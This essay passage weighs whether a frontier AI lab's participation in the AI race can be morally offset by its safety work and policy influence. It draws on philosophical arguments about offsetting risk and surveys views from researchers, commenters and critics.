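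Moral theories disagree about Jeff. One version of consequentialism requires people to choose the best set of actions open to them, and Jeff's isn't the best, because he could give the money and skip the meat. Another version depends on what he would otherwise have done, so his diet and donation together are permissible if he would have kept the $200. A Kantian would probably object to both versions, because a good deed toward one person doesn't change whether Jeff wronged another. In *Can we offset immorality?*, a blog post written well before Anthropic existed, Askell (2016) takes the more permissive side, assuming that morality is about harm. She argues that if someone makes sure to do at least as much good as harm, it shouldn't matter that the good and the harm go to different individuals. She expected the main objection to be that the person could have done the good without the harm.

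Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* responds to the philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, who describe a boat that leaks 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. If the boater also runs a machine that extracts 100 units, the trip seems acceptable. Suppose the boater instead pays a neighbor, Ned, to cancel a trip that would have leaked the same amount. The river ends up no more toxic than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity still think the boater has acted wrongly, because preventing someone else's risk generally can't make an action permissible in the way that removing one's own can.

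A law that restrains OpenAI and Google looks a lot like paying Ned. If Barry and Cullity are right, Anthropic gets little moral credit for such a law, however large the benefit. Finding and fixing software flaws before AI hackers exploit them would be closer to running the extractor.

Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity's rule is too strict. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units, each boat trip adds 100, and extraction costs $1 a unit. Ned plans to go boating but would stay at home for $50. A boater who spends $100 on extraction leaves 1,100 units in the river, because Ned goes too. A boater who pays Ned $50 to stay at home and spends $50 on extraction leaves 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first option and forbids the second, although the second is better for the people downstream. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least as much as full extraction would cost, using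 whatever mix of methods lowers the risk most.

That is more lenient, but it may not help a frontier lab. Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that if extractors don't exist, nobody may go boating, and that paying Ned to stay at home is no excuse. The boater would be using Ned's bad intentions to justify doing the same thing. Nobody yet knows how to remove the risk of losing control of a superhuman AI, and a lab that argues "if we don't build it, someone worse will" is likewise using what others would do to justify doing it itself.

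One good reply is that the people downstream gain nothing from the boater's trip, whereas in the favorable case the public ends up half a point safer. Another comes from Berkey, who accepts that one person's wrongful intentions can sometimes permit another to do harm. A bystander may injure an attacker to save the victim, for example, because the justification comes from the victim's interests. Berkey also notes that Barry and Cullity themselves allow a possible exception where preventing someone else's risk is necessary to lower the total risk. A lab that lowered the total risk could appeal to both points, though more comfortably if it weren't also earning billions of dollars from developing AI.

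Byrne defends offsetting more directly in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, arguing that it is legitimate to raise a risk of death and lower it by the same amount. The paper distinguishes raising the risk that someone will die from raising the risk that you will kill them. The argument helps with carbon emissions, where the harm mixes with everyone else's. It seems to help less with AI, because if Anthropic's model caused a catastrophe, a law that had made OpenAI's models safer would not change who had caused it.

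Even if a lab's influence on policy offsets the risk it adds through the race, that doesn't mean people have consented to the risk. They wouldn't have consented either if the lab stayed out and left them facing a higher risk from other companies. A legislature could provide something closer to consent by deciding which risks the labs may take. Someone can therefore believe both that Anthropic's participation lowers the total risk and that the company should need permission to take part. A law requiring that permission would have value beyond its effect on risk.

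### What people have concluded

As he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith judged the company to be "net positive in expectation". He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that the comparison should include what all its staff would be doing instead, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be. He holds this view even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that.

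Zarkesh looked at much the same considerations from inside the company and reached the opposite conclusion. The letter also identifies a bias in the inputs. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly on the grounds that it can't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Every counterfactual in the formula includes a guess about what rivals would do in Anthropic's absence, and a lab with that incentive will tend to guess too pessimistically. Outsiders should therefore be more skeptical of Anthropic's estimate of *a* than of its account of what it asked for.

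People who discuss AI safety careers online disagree in similar ways. Some commenters think even capabilities work at Anthropic is somewhat net positive, because the company is more able and inclined to do safety work than its competitors. One of them adds that this work would be the best choice only for someone unusually well suited to it, and can imagine changing their mind given more evidence. Critics answer that Anthropic's contribution to safety doesn't make up for its contribution to the race, and that taking part makes a catastrophe both sooner and more likely.

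Much of this disagreement is about how far ordinary safety measures, such as testing and monitoring, can reduce the risk. One defender estimated that the world spends roughly $200 billion on AI capabilities and $0.1 billion on alignment. On those figures, a company that added $10 billion to capabilities and $0.9 billion to alignment would increase the first by 5% and the second tenfold. That is a strong argument if more money leads to progress in alignment research. If the problem is so hard that no feasible amount of research will solve it in time, the tenfold increase does little to reduce the risk, and the 5% increase still brings the danger closer.

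Policy influence plays a surprisingly small part in favorable judgments of Anthropic. One commenter who considers its capabilities work net positive also thinks its policy advocacy has a bad track record. Carlsmith mentions support for regulation as one item on a long list and suspects he would have pushed harder for it than the company did. The people most inclined to approve of Anthropic mostly rely on its research and conduct, so they could accept that its policy influence is negative without changing their overall view.

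Some people would reverse the signs of both estimates. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) argues that Anthropic has damaged America's position in the AI race by begging for government intervention. For someone who believes this, *r* is negative because the rules do harm, and *h* may be negative too, because American labs ought to go faster. Such a person could approve of Anthropic's models and object only to its lobbying.

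Bengio's letter gives the bluntest advice to the labs' employees. He rejects the argument that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use such a system morally. He doesn't expect sufficient regulation to arrive in time, "even while the companies ask for it", which amounts to putting *r* close to zero for any rule the labs might still obtain. He also writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that principle can't guide the choice, because people face some risk whether or not a given lab races, and it would also rule out leaving the race if leaving raised the total risk.

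He has an interest in the matter, since LawZero is looking for the same people he is asking to leave. He says he isn't judging those who stay. His advice could be right for many of them even if Anthropic's net effect is positive, because an engineer who speeds up the next model adds to *t* and does little for *a*. His advice is weaker for someone whose job is telling legislators what the models can do, unless that person could tell them as much from outside the company.
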